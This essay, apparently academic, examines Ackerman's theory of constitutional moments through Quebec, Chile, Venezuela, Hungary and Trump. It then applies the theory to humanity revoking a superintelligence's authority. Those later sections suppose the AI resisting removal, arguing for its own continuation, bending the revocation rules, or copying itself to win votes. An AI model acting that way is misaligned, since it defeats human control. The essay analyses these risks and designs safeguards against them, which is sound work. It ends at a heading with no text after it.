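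Ackerman's critics doubt that he has shown how much the leaders mattered. In a review with the same title as his book, *Revolutionary Constitutions*, Arban, Bottini and Samararatne ask how he knows that Mandela's charisma did more for democracy in South Africa than the popularity of the African National Congress. They complain that he relies on leaders' speeches, although the public may have supported the leaders for different reasons. They also say that he does not apply his categories systematically across countries.

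Nicolò Zanon, a judge of Italy's Constitutional Court, makes a more specific objection in Baraggia and Violini's collection. Ackerman thinks the Italian court gained its authority by filling the vacuum after Alcide De Gasperi, the leading statesman of the post-war republic. Zanon replies that there was hardly a vacuum, because several anti-fascist parties had made the constitution together and remained strong. From 1956 until the 1970s, the court rarely reviewed laws passed by the new republic's parliament. It earned respect by striking down older laws, many of them from the Fascist period.

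These objections weaken Ackerman's history more than the idea of testing popular will. Agreement on a constitution among several rival parties is better evidence of broad support than one hero's endorsement. So Italy may be a stronger example of considered consent than it appears in Ackerman's account, which emphasizes De Gasperi.

### When the dispute is about who the people are

Choudhry's more fundamental criticism is that at least two of Ackerman's constitutional moments, the Founding and Reconstruction, were constitutional failures, in which the rules for amendment stopped working.

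No amendment rule is entirely neutral, because it has to specify whose consent counts. This is a problem because amendment rules are supposed to settle disputes, and the people who disagree have to regard the rules as neutral for that to work. The unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation treated Americans as the peoples of thirteen states. The nationalists of 1787 wanted to change this, so anyone who insisted on the rule was already siding against them.

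People who cannot agree about a statute can argue about the constitution, and if they cannot agree about that, they can use its amendment procedure. When the amendment procedure is itself in dispute, there is no higher procedure to turn to. Creating a special procedure for amending it would raise the same problem, because somebody would also have to decide who takes part in that.

Choudhry's main example is Quebec. Canada's constitution of 1867 was a British statute with no general procedure for Canadians to amend it themselves. In 1981 the federal government and nine provinces agreed on one, known as Part V, over Quebec's objections. Quebec's governments had argued for decades that the province held a veto, first because Confederation was a compact among the provinces and later because Canada was a partnership of two nations, one French and one English. Part V gave Quebec no general veto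 and treated it as one province among ten.

Quebec's separatist government therefore did not intend to use Part V when it held a referendum on sovereignty in 1995. Its bill would have let the provincial assembly declare independence. When a citizen challenged the plan in court, the government argued that public authority rests on the will of the people, and then withdrew from the case. Some federal politicians partly agreed. Allan Rock, Canada's justice minister, said that the legality of secession was a technical question and that "what matters more is the will of Quebecers".

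The separatists lost by about 50.6 percent to 49.4, on a turnout of more than 93 percent. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave on its own. In 1998 the court ruled that it could not, but that if "a clear majority" of Quebecers voted for secession on a clear question, the other governments would have a duty to negotiate. The constitution contains no such rule, and Choudhry argues that the judges in effect amended it without authority. He notes that they avoided mentioning Part V, perhaps because Quebec regarded it as illegitimate.

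Ackerman's stages would have been fairly easy to apply in Quebec. The independence movement formed a party, the Parti Québécois, which won office in 1976. It put its demand to the voters in 1980, lost by about 60 percent to 40, and tried again in 1995 after a long public argument with well-organised opponents. If it had gained one more percentage point in the second vote, an observer could have said with some confidence that a majority of Quebecers had made up their minds. But the stages would not have shown whether Quebecers were entitled to decide alone. Other Canadians also had a stake in the result, as did the Indigenous peoples of northern Quebec, who held their own referendums in 1995 and voted heavily against leaving Canada.

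A theory that starts with "we the people" must assume we already know who "we" are. A vote cannot settle that question, because somebody must first decide who belongs to the electorate. The American Civil War raised the same question, and the Union army had settled it before the elections of 1866.

The Canadian court left politicians to work out what a clear majority was, and the problem soon came back because each side chose itself as the certifier. In 2000 the Canadian parliament passed a law under which the House of Commons would judge whether a question and a majority were clear. Quebec's assembly replied with its own law, which said that half of the valid votes plus one was enough.

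Choudhry goes a little too far when he says that Ackerman should be read as a theorist of crisis instead of popular mobilisation. The rules for amendment can fail while the public seriously debates what should replace them, as happened in 1787. His account also fits the New Deal less well, since Roosevelt's supporters and opponents mostly agreed about who the American people were. But he has found that Ackerman's stages can help show what a people has decided only if both sides accept that it is one people and the right one to decide, a condition Ackerman leaves unstated.

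### Chile's two rejected drafts

Chile came close to testing a staged process under modern conditions. In October 2019 a rise in metro fares in Santiago set off the largest protests since the end of Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in 1990. Many protesters blamed the 1980 constitution, which Pinochet's regime had written and later governments had repeatedly amended. In November most parties in Congress agreed to let voters decide whether to replace it.

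Over the next four years Chileans voted five times. The figures are rounded.

| Date | What voters decided | Result | Turnout | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Whether to write a new constitution | 78% in favour | 51% | Voluntary |
| May 2021 | Who would sit in the convention | Independents and the left won most seats | Just over 40% | Voluntary |
| September 2022 | Whether to adopt the convention's draft | 62% against | 86% | Compulsory |
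| May 2023 | Who would sit in a new constitutional council | The right won a large majority | 85% | Compulsory |
| December 2023 | Whether to adopt the council's draft | 56% against | 84% | Compulsory |

The convention of 2021 had 155 members. Its rules balanced the numbers of men and women and reserved seventeen seats for Indigenous peoples. Each article needed the approval of two-thirds of the members, but the right had won too few seats to block anything alone. The convention's 388-article draft declared Chile a "plurinational" state, abolished the Senate in its existing form and guaranteed many social rights. After voters rejected it, Congress appointed a commission of experts to prepare a new text and had voters elect a council to revise it. The Republican Party, which had opposed replacing the old constitution at all, won the most seats on the council. Voters also rejected the council's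 conservative draft, and the constitution of 1980 remained in force.

One way to read these results is that the stages worked as intended. In 2020 voters agreed that they wanted a new constitution, but nobody had written one yet, so people with incompatible hopes could all vote yes. Voting on a draft showed whether they agreed on what it should say, which is the purpose of Ackerman's proposal stage. If Chile had let the convention adopt its own text, the country would have had a constitution that most voters did not want, imposed by a body that barely two-fifths of the electorate had turned out to choose.

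The alternative reading is that the votes differed because the electorate and its mood had changed, not because Chileans had thought harder about the constitution by 2022. The voters of 2020 were mostly people who cared enough to turn out during a pandemic, a year after the protests. In 2022 voting was compulsory, and millions of people who had stayed at home before took part. By then inflation was high, crime worried many voters, and President Gabriel Boric, who supported the draft, had become unpopular.

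The vote totals help to separate these explanations. About 7.6 million people voted in 2020, and about 5.9 million of them wanted a new constitution. Two years later, about 7.9 million people voted against the draft, more than the entire 2020 turnout, so the change in the voting rules clearly mattered a great deal. But only about 4.9 million voted for the draft. This means at least a million people who had voted to begin the process did not vote for the draft, and the new voters cannot account for that.

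Comparing 2022 with 2023 is more useful, because voting was compulsory both times and turnout was almost the same. Within fifteen months, much the same electorate rejected a draft from the left and then one from the right. If voters had simply swung to the right, the conservative draft should have passed. The two rejections suggest that many Chileans disliked having either side write the constitution for everyone. But the results alone cannot rule out a simpler explanation, that people were tired of the subject and distrusted politicians.

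I would lean towards the view that the staging caught a real mismatch, though it did so partly by accident.

Compulsory voting exposed the gap between the people who chose the convention and the people who had to live with its work, though the drafters of the process had not planned this. A better design would have used the same electorate throughout, so that a change in the result could only come from a change in opinion.

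The results also did not show what Chileans wanted instead. They could, without contradiction, prefer some new constitution to the old one and still dislike both drafts. The old constitution survived without ever winning a free vote. Pinochet's dictatorship reported that about two-thirds of voters had approved it in a 1980 plebiscite, but it held that vote without electoral rolls.

Two of Ackerman's conditions were also only weakly met. The protests of 2019 had no leader and no party, so no organisation could hold the coalition together once drafting began. Choudhry's problem appeared in the draft, where the word "plurinational" implied that Chile contained several peoples. Supporters saw this as overdue recognition of Indigenous nations, while many opponents thought it divided a single people into groups with different rights.

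### Refounding from above

Chile's presidents did not control the process, and both drafts could fail. A sitting leader can use the same language and many of the same steps to strengthen his position.

Hugo Chávez looked rather like one of Ackerman's revolutionary outsiders. He led a failed coup in Venezuela as an army officer in 1992 and spent two years in prison. He then ran for president on a promise to call a constituent assembly, and won in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote. The old parties had lost most of the public's respect, so he had a good claim to have put a fundamental question on the agenda.

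The process that followed was much too fast. The 1961 constitution did not provide for a constituent assembly, but the Supreme Court allowed Chávez to hold a referendum on calling one. In April 1999 nearly nine in ten voters approved the proposal, though more than 60 percent of the electorate did not vote. In July his supporters won over 90 percent of the assembly's seats, under electoral rules that gave them a far larger share of seats than of votes. In August the assembly claimed emergency powers over the courts and restricted the elected Congress, where the opposition still had a majority. Voters approved the new constitution in December, with about 72 percent in favour and a turnout of about 44 percent.

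Venezuelans voted three times within eight months, and Chávez won each time. Ackerman values repeated votes because they give opponents time to regroup, but before the final vote, the assembly weakened the institutions from which opponents might have resisted. For the same reason, the Supreme Court's retreat was poor evidence of what the public had decided.

A later episode shows another way to misuse repetition. In December 2007 voters narrowly rejected a package of constitutional changes, one of which would have let Chávez run for president any number of times. Fourteen months later he held another referendum on removing term limits and won. A leader who can choose when to hold a vote, and can hold another after losing, may need to win only once to settle the question.

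Hungary's refounding was entirely legal, which makes it a better test of Ackerman's approach. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53 percent of the vote. The electoral system turned this into just over two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution. Orbán called the result a revolution at the ballot box, although Fidesz had not campaigned on a new constitution. The government sent citizens a questionnaire about what the new text should contain, but most did not return it. The government presented its draft in March 2011, and parliament adopted it about five weeks later without a referendum, after a debate that the Socialists and Greens boycotted.

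Before this, the new majority had repealed a rule that required four-fifths of parliament to agree on how to prepare a new constitution. It had also limited the Constitutional Court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget. Each step followed the amendment procedure then in force, so the result would have passed a test based only on whether the government obeyed the rules.

Ackerman's stages do better here. Fidesz put no specific proposal to voters in 2010, gave the public a few weeks to debate the one it later produced, and never sought a ratifying vote. In 2014 it kept its two-thirds majority with about 45 percent of the vote, under an electoral law it had written. Ackerman's condition of fair opposition matters more than the number of victories. An admirer could call 2014 the further victory he requires, but a win is weaker evidence of considered popular will when the government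 has changed the rules in its own favour.

These two cases suggest that a ruler can stage some parts of the test. He can send the signal through friendly broadcasters, write the proposal, choose the date of the vote and replace the judges. A real risk of losing is much harder to fake, as is the acceptance of opponents who are free to refuse. De Gaulle's resignation in 1969 and the Republicans' acceptance of the New Deal are valuable evidence because neither was required. But such evidence usually appears years after the new constitution.

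### Presidents and the argument about Trump

In Ackerman's account of American history, presidents play the leading part in the movement-party-presidency pattern, but he does not recommend the American presidency to other countries. In a 2000 article he argued for what he called constrained parliamentarianism, in which the government depends on an elected chamber, and a written constitution, a court and other independent bodies limit both. Choudhry notes that Ackerman thinks this system suits dualist democracy better than the American separation of powers does.

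He later became more worried. In *The Decline and Fall of the American Republic* (2010), he warned that the presidency had become a platform for extremism and lawlessness. More recently, in a lecture at Mexico's national university on rebuilding American democracy after Donald Trump, he proposed closer Senate oversight of the White House and a Supreme Executive Tribunal to check the President.

These views are not strictly inconsistent. Ackerman can say that movements have used the presidency because Article V gave them few alternatives, and that the office is dangerous when its holder lacks a real movement or mandate. But this requires people to tell a movement's President from a demagogue while he is in office, and he can use the same powers to speak for the people or to pretend that he does.

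Ackerman's comments on Boris Johnson suggest how he would judge a doubtful claim. In his afterword to Baraggia and Violini's collection, he disputes that the 2019 election gave Johnson a "popular mandate" to take Britain out of the European Union. By his count, parties opposed to a quick exit won 52 percent of the vote, while the Conservatives and their allies won 46. He adds that even these figures may be misleading, because some voters chose Johnson only to keep the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, out of office.

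This is the same bundling problem that critics raised about Roosevelt's 1936 victory, though Ackerman gave it less weight in that case. He could reply that Roosevelt won a series of elections, and that Britain's tradition of insider government gives a single result less constitutional meaning. Still, a fair test should discount votes cast out of dislike for Alf Landon as well as those cast out of dislike for Corbyn.

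The same dispute arose in the United States when Trump returned to office in January 2025. A column in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) argued that his numerous executive orders, many of which defied existing law, might begin another transformation like those Ackerman describes. It left open whether the result would be a renewed constitution or a decline into "Caesarism", and pointed out that the size of the changes could not settle the question. That is right, since Chávez and Orbán also made large changes.

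Some judges may have seen the period in similar terms. The Criminal Law Library Blog's *Dualist Democracy and the Trump Administration* summarises an article by Roger Citron about *Abrego Garcia v. Noem*, the case of a man the government wrongly deported to El Salvador. Citron reads Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson's opinion through Ackerman's theory and suggests that Americans may be witnessing an attempt at higher lawmaking, which is a much weaker claim than saying it has succeeded. If Citron is right, a judge who resists the attempt is playing the role that Ackerman assigns to a preservationist institution, whichever side eventually wins.

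An essay in the *Boston Review* by the law professors Jedediah Britton-Purdy and David Pozen, as summarised by Persuasion, considers three possibilities for the United States. The country may be turning into an authoritarian system, long-standing antidemocratic trends may be reaching their conclusion, or the country may be going through a rare but democratically legitimate shift to the right after nearly a century of movement to the left. Only the third possibility would make Trump's second term a constitutional moment.

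emptywheel rejects that possibility on several grounds, which are not equally good. The post, from a blog strongly opposed to Trump, points out that he has never won a majority of the popular vote. But Lincoln won only about 40 percent in 1860, and Ackerman still treats his election as a signal. The lack of a majority counts against a claim that the people have ratified something, not against a claim that a movement has won a hearing.

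The post's argument about the proposal is better. It equates Trump's programme with Project 2025, a detailed plan for government written by conservative groups, and notes that he disowned the plan during the campaign because it was so unpopular. If that description is accurate, voters did not approve his programme in 2024, because he had told them the plan was not his. But Trump campaigned openly on tariffs and deportations, so this argument does not cover everything he has done.

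emptywheel also thinks the Supreme Court is too close to Trump to resist him. If so, his victories in that court tell us little about the public, since nothing there forces him back to the voters as the Court's resistance forced Roosevelt.

Trump's supporters have a fairer case than the post allows. Their movement took over a major party, lost the presidency in 2020, and won it back in 2024 against opponents who had every chance to organise. It has been more persistent than the Populists or the Great Society. But it lacks a definite constitutional measure and a national victory won after opponents have had time to answer that measure. The congressional elections of November 2026 will be the first such contest. A Republican win would not complete the process, and losing the House would leave the movement short of the standard Ackerman applied to Reagan.

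## What would the stages require if humanity wanted to revoke a superintelligence's authority?

Using Ackerman's stages to judge whether humanity has withdrawn power from a superintelligence extends his theory a long way, and the extension needs its own justification.

Recent legal writing on AI approaches the subject differently. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce the law as well as obey it, which would be a problem for any theory that bases the law's authority on its human origins. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) discusses whether AI systems should ever become legal persons, and asks whether humanity "will still control the pen" if they do.

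*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) borrows directly from Ackerman. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. Abiri says this document reflects the company's own values and did not come from "a democratic process or a constitutional moment." He also objects that the company addresses humanity in general rather than an identifiable political community. He proposes that each country write its own AI constitution in four steps: the country educates the public about AI, citizens contribute ideas, a small group drafts the text largely out of public view, and the public ratifies it, perhaps by referendum or through an elected body.

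These steps look a little like Ackerman's but are much easier to complete. Nobody has to build a movement, opponents get no special chance to organise, and one vote is enough, so an efficient government could finish in a year or two. The plan might not produce a constitutional moment, though Abiri calls it a thought experiment, so it would be unfair to press this criticism too hard.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on building superintelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among its backers. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, gives the full wording.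 The prohibition would last until scientists widely agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the work has "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify how to establish that buy-in.

The institute also published a poll in which 64 percent of Americans surveyed said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, said that the institute had asked humanity, "and they think it's unacceptable". Ackerman would call this synecdoche, because it treats a sample from one country as if it were all of humanity. A poll also can't show whether respondents thought carefully about the question.

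Suppose a superintelligence has governed the world well for thirty years under a grant of authority that humanity approved. National governments still exist but handle only local business. A growing number of people want to take the authority back.

### Who could give the signal?

In American history, a President, Congress or the Supreme Court could put a movement's question before the whole country. No president or legislature represents the whole world, and the only government with worldwide reach is the one the movement wants to remove.

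Burke-White and Slaughter (2002), in *An International Constitutional Moment*, gave the role to states. Soon after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, they cited Ackerman and argued that the world's nations faced a moment like 1945, when states pledged in the United Nations Charter not to use force against one another. They proposed a new article to forbid states and individuals from deliberately targeting civilians in any armed conflict. They quoted Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, who said six weeks after the attacks that few events had galvanised the international system so completely "in so short a time". Under Ackerman's stages, that speed would be a reason for doubt, since the stages are supposed to screen out reactions to a shock.

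Fischer-Lescano (2005), in *Redefining Sovereignty via International Constitutional Moments?*, objects that Burke-White and Slaughter turn politicians' statements into law and never identify the rule by which the law changed. The United States justified its war in Afghanistan as self-defence, which the Charter already allowed, so its officials were not claiming to create a new principle. Barnett made much the same objection about the New Deal. The objection is weaker against the part of Burke-White and Slaughter's essay that openly proposes a new rule, but it is a good reason to write down in advance what counts as a signal.

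A demand for revocation from the United Nations General Assembly, the obvious body to make one, would be rather weak evidence that anyone else wanted it. The Assembly has 193 members with one vote each, and many of their governments never won a free election. National politicians would also gain more from revocation than almost anyone else, because they would get their old powers back.

A petition would bypass politicians. European Union citizens can ask for new laws by collecting a million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven member countries. The same share of the world's population would be roughly 18 million people. But signing is easy. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on its superintelligence statement on the day news of it appeared. Ackerman wants evidence that people have given something up. A petition could come closer to this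 if organisers had to collect the signatures in person, in countries on every inhabited continent, and do it again two years later.

The best signal would probably combine such a petition with votes in several elected national assemblies. The threshold could be fairly low, because a signal only opens the question, and a mistaken one would lead to some years of argument. But it should be high enough to prevent a new revocation attempt every year, because most people would stop listening.

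### What would the proposal have to settle?

The successful American movements mostly replaced one set of rules with another, but revoking a superintelligence's authority would not by itself establish a replacement. People who want a world federation, independent nations or no government at all could all support revocation under the slogan "Give power back to humanity".

Burke-White and Slaughter accidentally show how little such agreement can mean. As evidence that everyone accepts some idea of protecting civilians, they mention that even Osama bin Laden recognised it, though he claimed that the people killed in the Twin Towers were not civilians because they worked for the American system. The attacker and the victims can both endorse the principle and still disagree on the important question of whom it protects.

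A proposal to revoke the superintelligence's authority would need to specify at least:

- which powers end, and on what date;
- who makes laws and commands the police and armies from that day;
- who runs the hospitals, power grids and payment systems, and how they have shown that they can;
- whether the laws and court judgments of the past thirty years stay in force;
- whether engineers destroy the superintelligence, keep it in reserve or retain it as an adviser.

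Legal continuity would be easier to preserve than essential services. When Britain left the European Union, Parliament first converted most of the EU law that applied there into British law, so that courts and businesses would not face gaps in the law. But after thirty years of relying on a superintelligence, few people might know how to run an electricity grid without its help. Voters would need to see human staff operate the essential systems for some months before the final vote, since a promise alone would give them little assurance.

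Britain also shows what happens when voters end an arrangement without choosing its successor. In 2016 they voted to leave the European Union by about 52 percent to 48, on a ballot paper that did not mention terms. For a long time afterward, no particular way of leaving had a majority in Parliament, and in early 2019 the House of Commons rejected the government's withdrawal agreement three times.

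West Germany's founders addressed a similar problem in the 1949 Basic Law, which lets parliament dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor in the same vote. They remembered that parties in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, had joined to bring down governments they could not agree to replace. A matching rule for a superintelligence would make a revocation valid only if voters approved a new government along with it.

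The rule could leave an unpopular ruler in place. Suppose 40 percent of voters want to keep the superintelligence, 35 percent want a world federation and 25 percent want independent nations. Sixty percent want the superintelligence gone, but if each group of opponents prefers it to the other group's plan, the federation loses to it 65 to 35 and independence loses to it 75 to 25.

This result is less unfair than it looks, because a majority prefers the superintelligence to each available alternative. The rule does serious harm when people vote tactically. Someone who wants independent nations but prefers a federation to the superintelligence might still vote against the federation, hoping that independence will be proposed next. Enough such voters could keep the superintelligence in power even when most people want to remove it on any terms.

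The original grant could reduce this danger by naming an interim government to take over for a fixed period if voters chose revocation but could not agree on what should follow. Its members would have to practise governing during the thirty years when they were not needed. They would also have an interest in getting the job, so they should have no part in deciding whether the vote had succeeded.

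### How would the ruler's supporters get a fair hearing?

In Ackerman's cases, the defenders of the old order usually began with money, social standing and the courts on their side. The superintelligence would have far greater advantages, but its human supporters might be weak. People who are content with their government rarely form movements to defend it. Most of them would be leading the private lives that Ackerman describes, and might not hear of the campaign until it was already winning. Supporters of revocation could also accuse the superintelligence's defenders of betraying their own species, and many people would stay quiet to avoid that charge.

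Fair opposition would therefore need deliberate help. In the 2016 referendum, Britain's Electoral Commission chose an official campaign for each side, offered each up to £600,000 of public money and let each spend up to £7 million. A world campaign could use similar rules, with larger sums to pay for campaigning in every major language. The movement would also need protection, because it would have to organise over networks the superintelligence ran.

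Abiri's first step, public education, would be much harder here because the superintelligence would know more than anyone about its own record, and both sides would depend on its figures. Human auditors could publish a common account of what had happened to health, income and freedom under its rule, and open the raw records to both sides. This would not settle whether people could trust what they read if the superintelligence could also influence it.

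A panel of ordinary citizens could then question both sides in public. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate change chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to deliberate online. Such a panel therefore seems practical, although each member stood for nearly 80 million people. A panel can show voters how the main arguments hold up under serious examination. Its report should come out at least a year before the vote, because voters still need time to think the arguments through for themselves.

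### Who belongs to the people?

Someone has to decide who may vote before the votes can be counted. In *A Dangerous Myth* (2005), Slaughter criticizes fellow law professor Jed Rubenfeld's description of how Europeans and Americans see constitutional law as "both wrong and deeply worrying". Rubenfeld had argued that Europeans embrace "international constitutionalism", in which fundamental law expresses universal principles, while Americans prefer "democratic constitutionalism", in which a nation gives that law to itself.

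Whether or not Rubenfeld's distinction accurately describes Europe and America, it raises a serious difficulty here because Ackerman's theory falls on its democratic side. If only a self-governing people can make higher law, and humanity is not such a people, then no worldwide vote could pass his test. Abiri's objection to writing a constitution for "humanity" raises a similar difficulty.

Political philosophers disagree about whether the world could be a single electorate. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it. He accepted that this would give almost everybody a vote on almost everything. That sounds unworkable for a local road, but it gives a simple and rather attractive answer for removing a world government. Sarah Song replied in 2012 that democracy depends on equal rights and a sense of solidarity, and that states are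 where people have managed to secure them.

Sharing a ruler is not enough to answer Song's objection, though thirty years under one government might weaken it, since people everywhere would by then share laws, officials and grievances. The subjects of the British Empire shared a ruler for generations, but they formed dozens of separate nations when they left the empire.

Some countries might therefore prefer to leave individually. A country that had joined by its own decision could take back its share of authority without anyone having to settle whether humanity is one people. This is the best solution where it works, but it fails for anything that countries can only manage together, such as the climate, pandemics or dangerous weapons. Those may be the main reasons for having a world ruler.

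AI systems raise a further question about membership. Chesterman notes that the law recognised enslaved people, women and Indigenous peoples as full persons only after long struggles. He thinks legal systems could extend personhood to AI but should not do so now. Even if future voters disagree with him, they would have good reason to keep AI systems out of this vote, because a superintelligence that could copy itself could create enough voters to win.

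### Which votes would ratify?

Ackerman's written procedure requires two referendums on the same text. A revocation could use this procedure, with about four years between the votes. Chile's experience suggests why the electorate should be the same each time. The counting rule is more contentious. For example, a world of five countries with 100 million voters might vote as follows.

| Country | Voters (millions) | For revocation | Against | Country's verdict |
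|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 | 15 | Revoke |
| B | 20 | 9 | 11 | Keep |
| C | 10 | 4 | 6 | Keep |
| D | 10 | 4 | 6 | Keep |
| E | 10 | 3 | 7 | Keep |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 | Keep, by four to one |

Revocation wins by 55 million to 45 million if every person's vote counts equally, but loses by four to one if the outcome depends on majorities within countries. It also fails under a double majority, which requires most voters and most countries.

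Real populations are at least as uneven. India and China hold more than a third of the world's people, while the least populous half of United Nations members hold less than a tenth. Counting votes by country would let that tenth outvote everyone else. Ackerman finds the same flaw in Article V, on a much smaller scale.

When votes are counted by person, one government's false count can change the worldwide result, and this weakness matters more in a world with dictatorships. Suppose that A's voters had really divided evenly, 25 million to 25 million, and that its government had reported the false figures in the table. The lie would turn a worldwide defeat for revocation, by 55 million to 45 million, into a victory. Under a count by country, it would change one of the five verdicts. Independent observers could reduce the risk, but a rule that limits the damage from one false count is still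 valuable.

Double majority rules exist in practice, and they protect small communities from large ones. Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to amend its constitution. In November 2020, an initiative on corporate responsibility won 50.7 percent of the vote there but failed because most cantons rejected it.

A double majority also gives great power to whoever words the question. In the example, revocation fails because it wins only one country. But if the ballot had asked whether the superintelligence should continue to govern, that proposal would also have failed, because it would have won four countries but only 45 percent of the voters. The wording would therefore decide whether the superintelligence kept its authority, even if no voter's opinion changed. The people who wrote the grant would have to choose openly what happens when neither side wins a double majority.

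Nigeria has a milder rule requiring widespread support. To win outright, a presidential candidate needs the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states. If revocation needed a majority of all voters and a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of countries, it would pass in the example, since even E gave it 30 percent. This seems the best of the rules considered here, because it stops one or two giant countries from deciding alone without letting a small minority of the world's people overrule the rest. A dishonest government could still inflate the total, so the rule would work only with outside observers at the count.

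### What happens during the ten years?

The stages would require a signal, a definite proposal, several years of argument and two votes four years apart. This would take about a decade, and the superintelligence would govern throughout. American reformers were in a better position because they often held office while voters were still judging them. By 1936, for example, people had lived with parts of the New Deal for three years. A revocation movement would have no such record, so voters would have to compare the government they knew with one they had only heard described.

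A trial between the two worldwide votes could help. One region might return to human rule for four years while everyone else watched. Voters would learn more from this than from another four years of speeches. The evidence would still be imperfect, because volunteers might choose an unusually capable region and the superintelligence would still control much of what the region traded and used.

Waiting also changes who decides. At recent birth rates, more than a billion people would reach voting age during the decade. Balkin doubted that the American public of 1974 was the same one that began arguing about *Brown*, and his doubt would apply here too. Holding two votes four years apart partly addresses this problem, since most people who voted in the second could also have voted in the first.

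How much harm the delay does depends on why people want revocation. If the superintelligence is as benevolent as the case supposes, ten more years of its rule do little harm, and the people who granted its authority wanted this kind of patience. But some people may want revocation because they suspect it is no longer benevolent. If they are right, ten years could be far too long, and the superintelligence could use the time to make its removal impossible.

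A procedure slow enough to outlast a panic would be too slow to stop a disaster, so the two purposes need separate procedures. For emergencies, a human court or a special assembly could have the power to suspend some of the superintelligence's authority for a few months, after which the suspension would lapse unless voters extended it. Because the suspension would expire, it could have a lower threshold than permanent revocation. It would have to keep hospitals and power supplies running, or a frightened public could quickly do much of the harm that the long process exists to prevent.

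A standstill rule would also help from the first signal onwards. Governments in Britain and Australia customarily avoid major new commitments during an election campaign. The superintelligence could likewise keep running existing services without acquiring new powers, changing the voting rules or closing any institution that would be needed after its departure. Human officials would have to keep learning their future jobs. Otherwise, revocation would become less practical with every year the process lasted.

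### Could the superintelligence play the Supreme Court's part?

In Ackerman's account, the Supreme Court that resisted the New Deal in 1935 and 1936 was defending the people's last considered decision. The superintelligence also holds its power under such a decision, so it could argue that it has a duty to refuse early demands for its removal, explain why, and wait to see whether the demands last.

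This argument has some merit. A ruler that resigned whenever a large crowd asked it to would give the crowd what the people who granted its authority feared. And if people still voted for revocation after hearing the ruler's case against it for years, the result would be better evidence of their judgment than a vote nobody had opposed.

But the superintelligence would be defending its own job. The justices had an interest in the Court's authority, but they would have kept their seats whichever side won. Hamilton thought the courts could be trusted with judicial review partly because they had "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depended on others to carry out their decisions. The superintelligence would have force, will and judgment. No president could threaten to add members to it, and it would not grow old and retire, as the conservative justices did. American resistance gave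 way because the movement had lawful means of overcoming it, whereas the only lawful means against a superintelligence would be those provided in the grant of authority.

Kolt's point about AI making law adds to the concern. After thirty years, the superintelligence might have written most of the world's statutes and decided most of its court cases. It could then interpret "a definite proposal" or "a fair hearing" so strictly that no movement ever qualified, though each ruling might look reasonable by itself. The revocation rules should therefore be the one part of the law it may not amend or interpret.

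Britain's Parliament Act of 1911 is a model for a safer form of resistance. It took away the House of Lords' power to block most bills but let the Lords delay them for about two years. The superintelligence could have a similar right to delay its removal. Like the Court, it could resist at first, refusing to leave after the first successful vote. It could then publish its reasons and require a second vote, whose result it would have to obey.

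A human court could decide whether the movement had met each requirement, and would be more neutral than the superintelligence. But its judges might be too timid to resist a popular movement, or too dependent on the superintelligence to admit that the movement had won. It seems wiser to have the superintelligence argue for its own continuation and human judges decide. Even this arrangement assumes that the superintelligence is willing to give up its authority when the judges rule against it.

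### Must the original grant have passed the same test?

Dualism gives extra protection only to decisions that the people made with extra care. If humanity argued about the grant of authority for ten years and approved it twice, a temporary majority should not be able to cancel it. If a few governments signed a treaty one summer, or a company's product gradually took over one public task after another, the people never made a considered decision about it. The superintelligence would then hold its authority under ordinary law, and an ordinary majority should be able to revoke it.

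A gradual transfer of authority is probably more likely. Kolt observes that programmers are already beginning to cede authority to AI agents that pursue complex goals by themselves. Each step may be sensible, but nobody votes on it. A superintelligence that gained authority this way could not claim that a constitutional moment had authorized its rule, however well it governed. Neither could one whose makers relied on "strong public buy-in" and treated a favourable poll as proof of it.

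Germany's Basic Law had a weak beginning that long acceptance repaired, but Germans could vote, protest and change governments while they came to accept it. Thirty quiet years under a superintelligence would be weaker evidence of acceptance, because people might have stayed quiet out of dependence or because they had no alternative left to compare it with.

Britain's membership of the European Union shows how hard it can be to compare a grant of authority with its revocation. Parliament took the country into what was then the European Community in 1973, and about 67 percent of voters confirmed the decision in a 1975 referendum. In 2016, about 52 percent voted to leave. Some people who wanted to stay thought such a narrow majority should not undo such a large one. Under Ackerman's principles, neither referendum completed the stages, so both count as single decisions of roughly equal standing,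 and the later one takes precedence.

If the grant did pass every stage, a revocation should require the same time and fair hearing, because these protect against haste in either direction. Requiring the same majority is harder to defend. Suppose the grant needed 60 percent of the vote and got it, and that thirty years later 58 percent vote twice to end it. Under a symmetrical rule, the superintelligence would go on governing even though most people had considered the question for a decade and voted to end its authority. Hamilton's comparison with an agent suggests that revocation should be easier than the grant. A client may need witnesses and a notary to give someone power over his affairs, but he does not usually need the same formalities to withdraw it.

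The later voters would also know what life under the superintelligence was like, whereas the people who made the grant could only guess. This supports a lower hurdle for revocation. But many of the later voters would never have lived under human government and might badly underestimate what they would lose by revoking the grant. That is a good reason to make them wait and listen before deciding, but a weaker reason to let a minority overrule them afterward.

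An unequal rule is easier to accept if neither choice is final. Engineers could keep the superintelligence intact but without power for some years after a revocation, so that people could make a new grant if they regretted the decision. The grant could also expire every twenty years unless voters renewed it. Supporters of the superintelligence would then have to win over the public each time, and a population that had stopped paying attention would lose its ruler by default. That might be a serious loss if the ruler was a good one, so an expiring grant would need the same interim government and trained human staff as a revocation.

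## Would passing the stages prove a settled judgment if the superintelligence could influence them?

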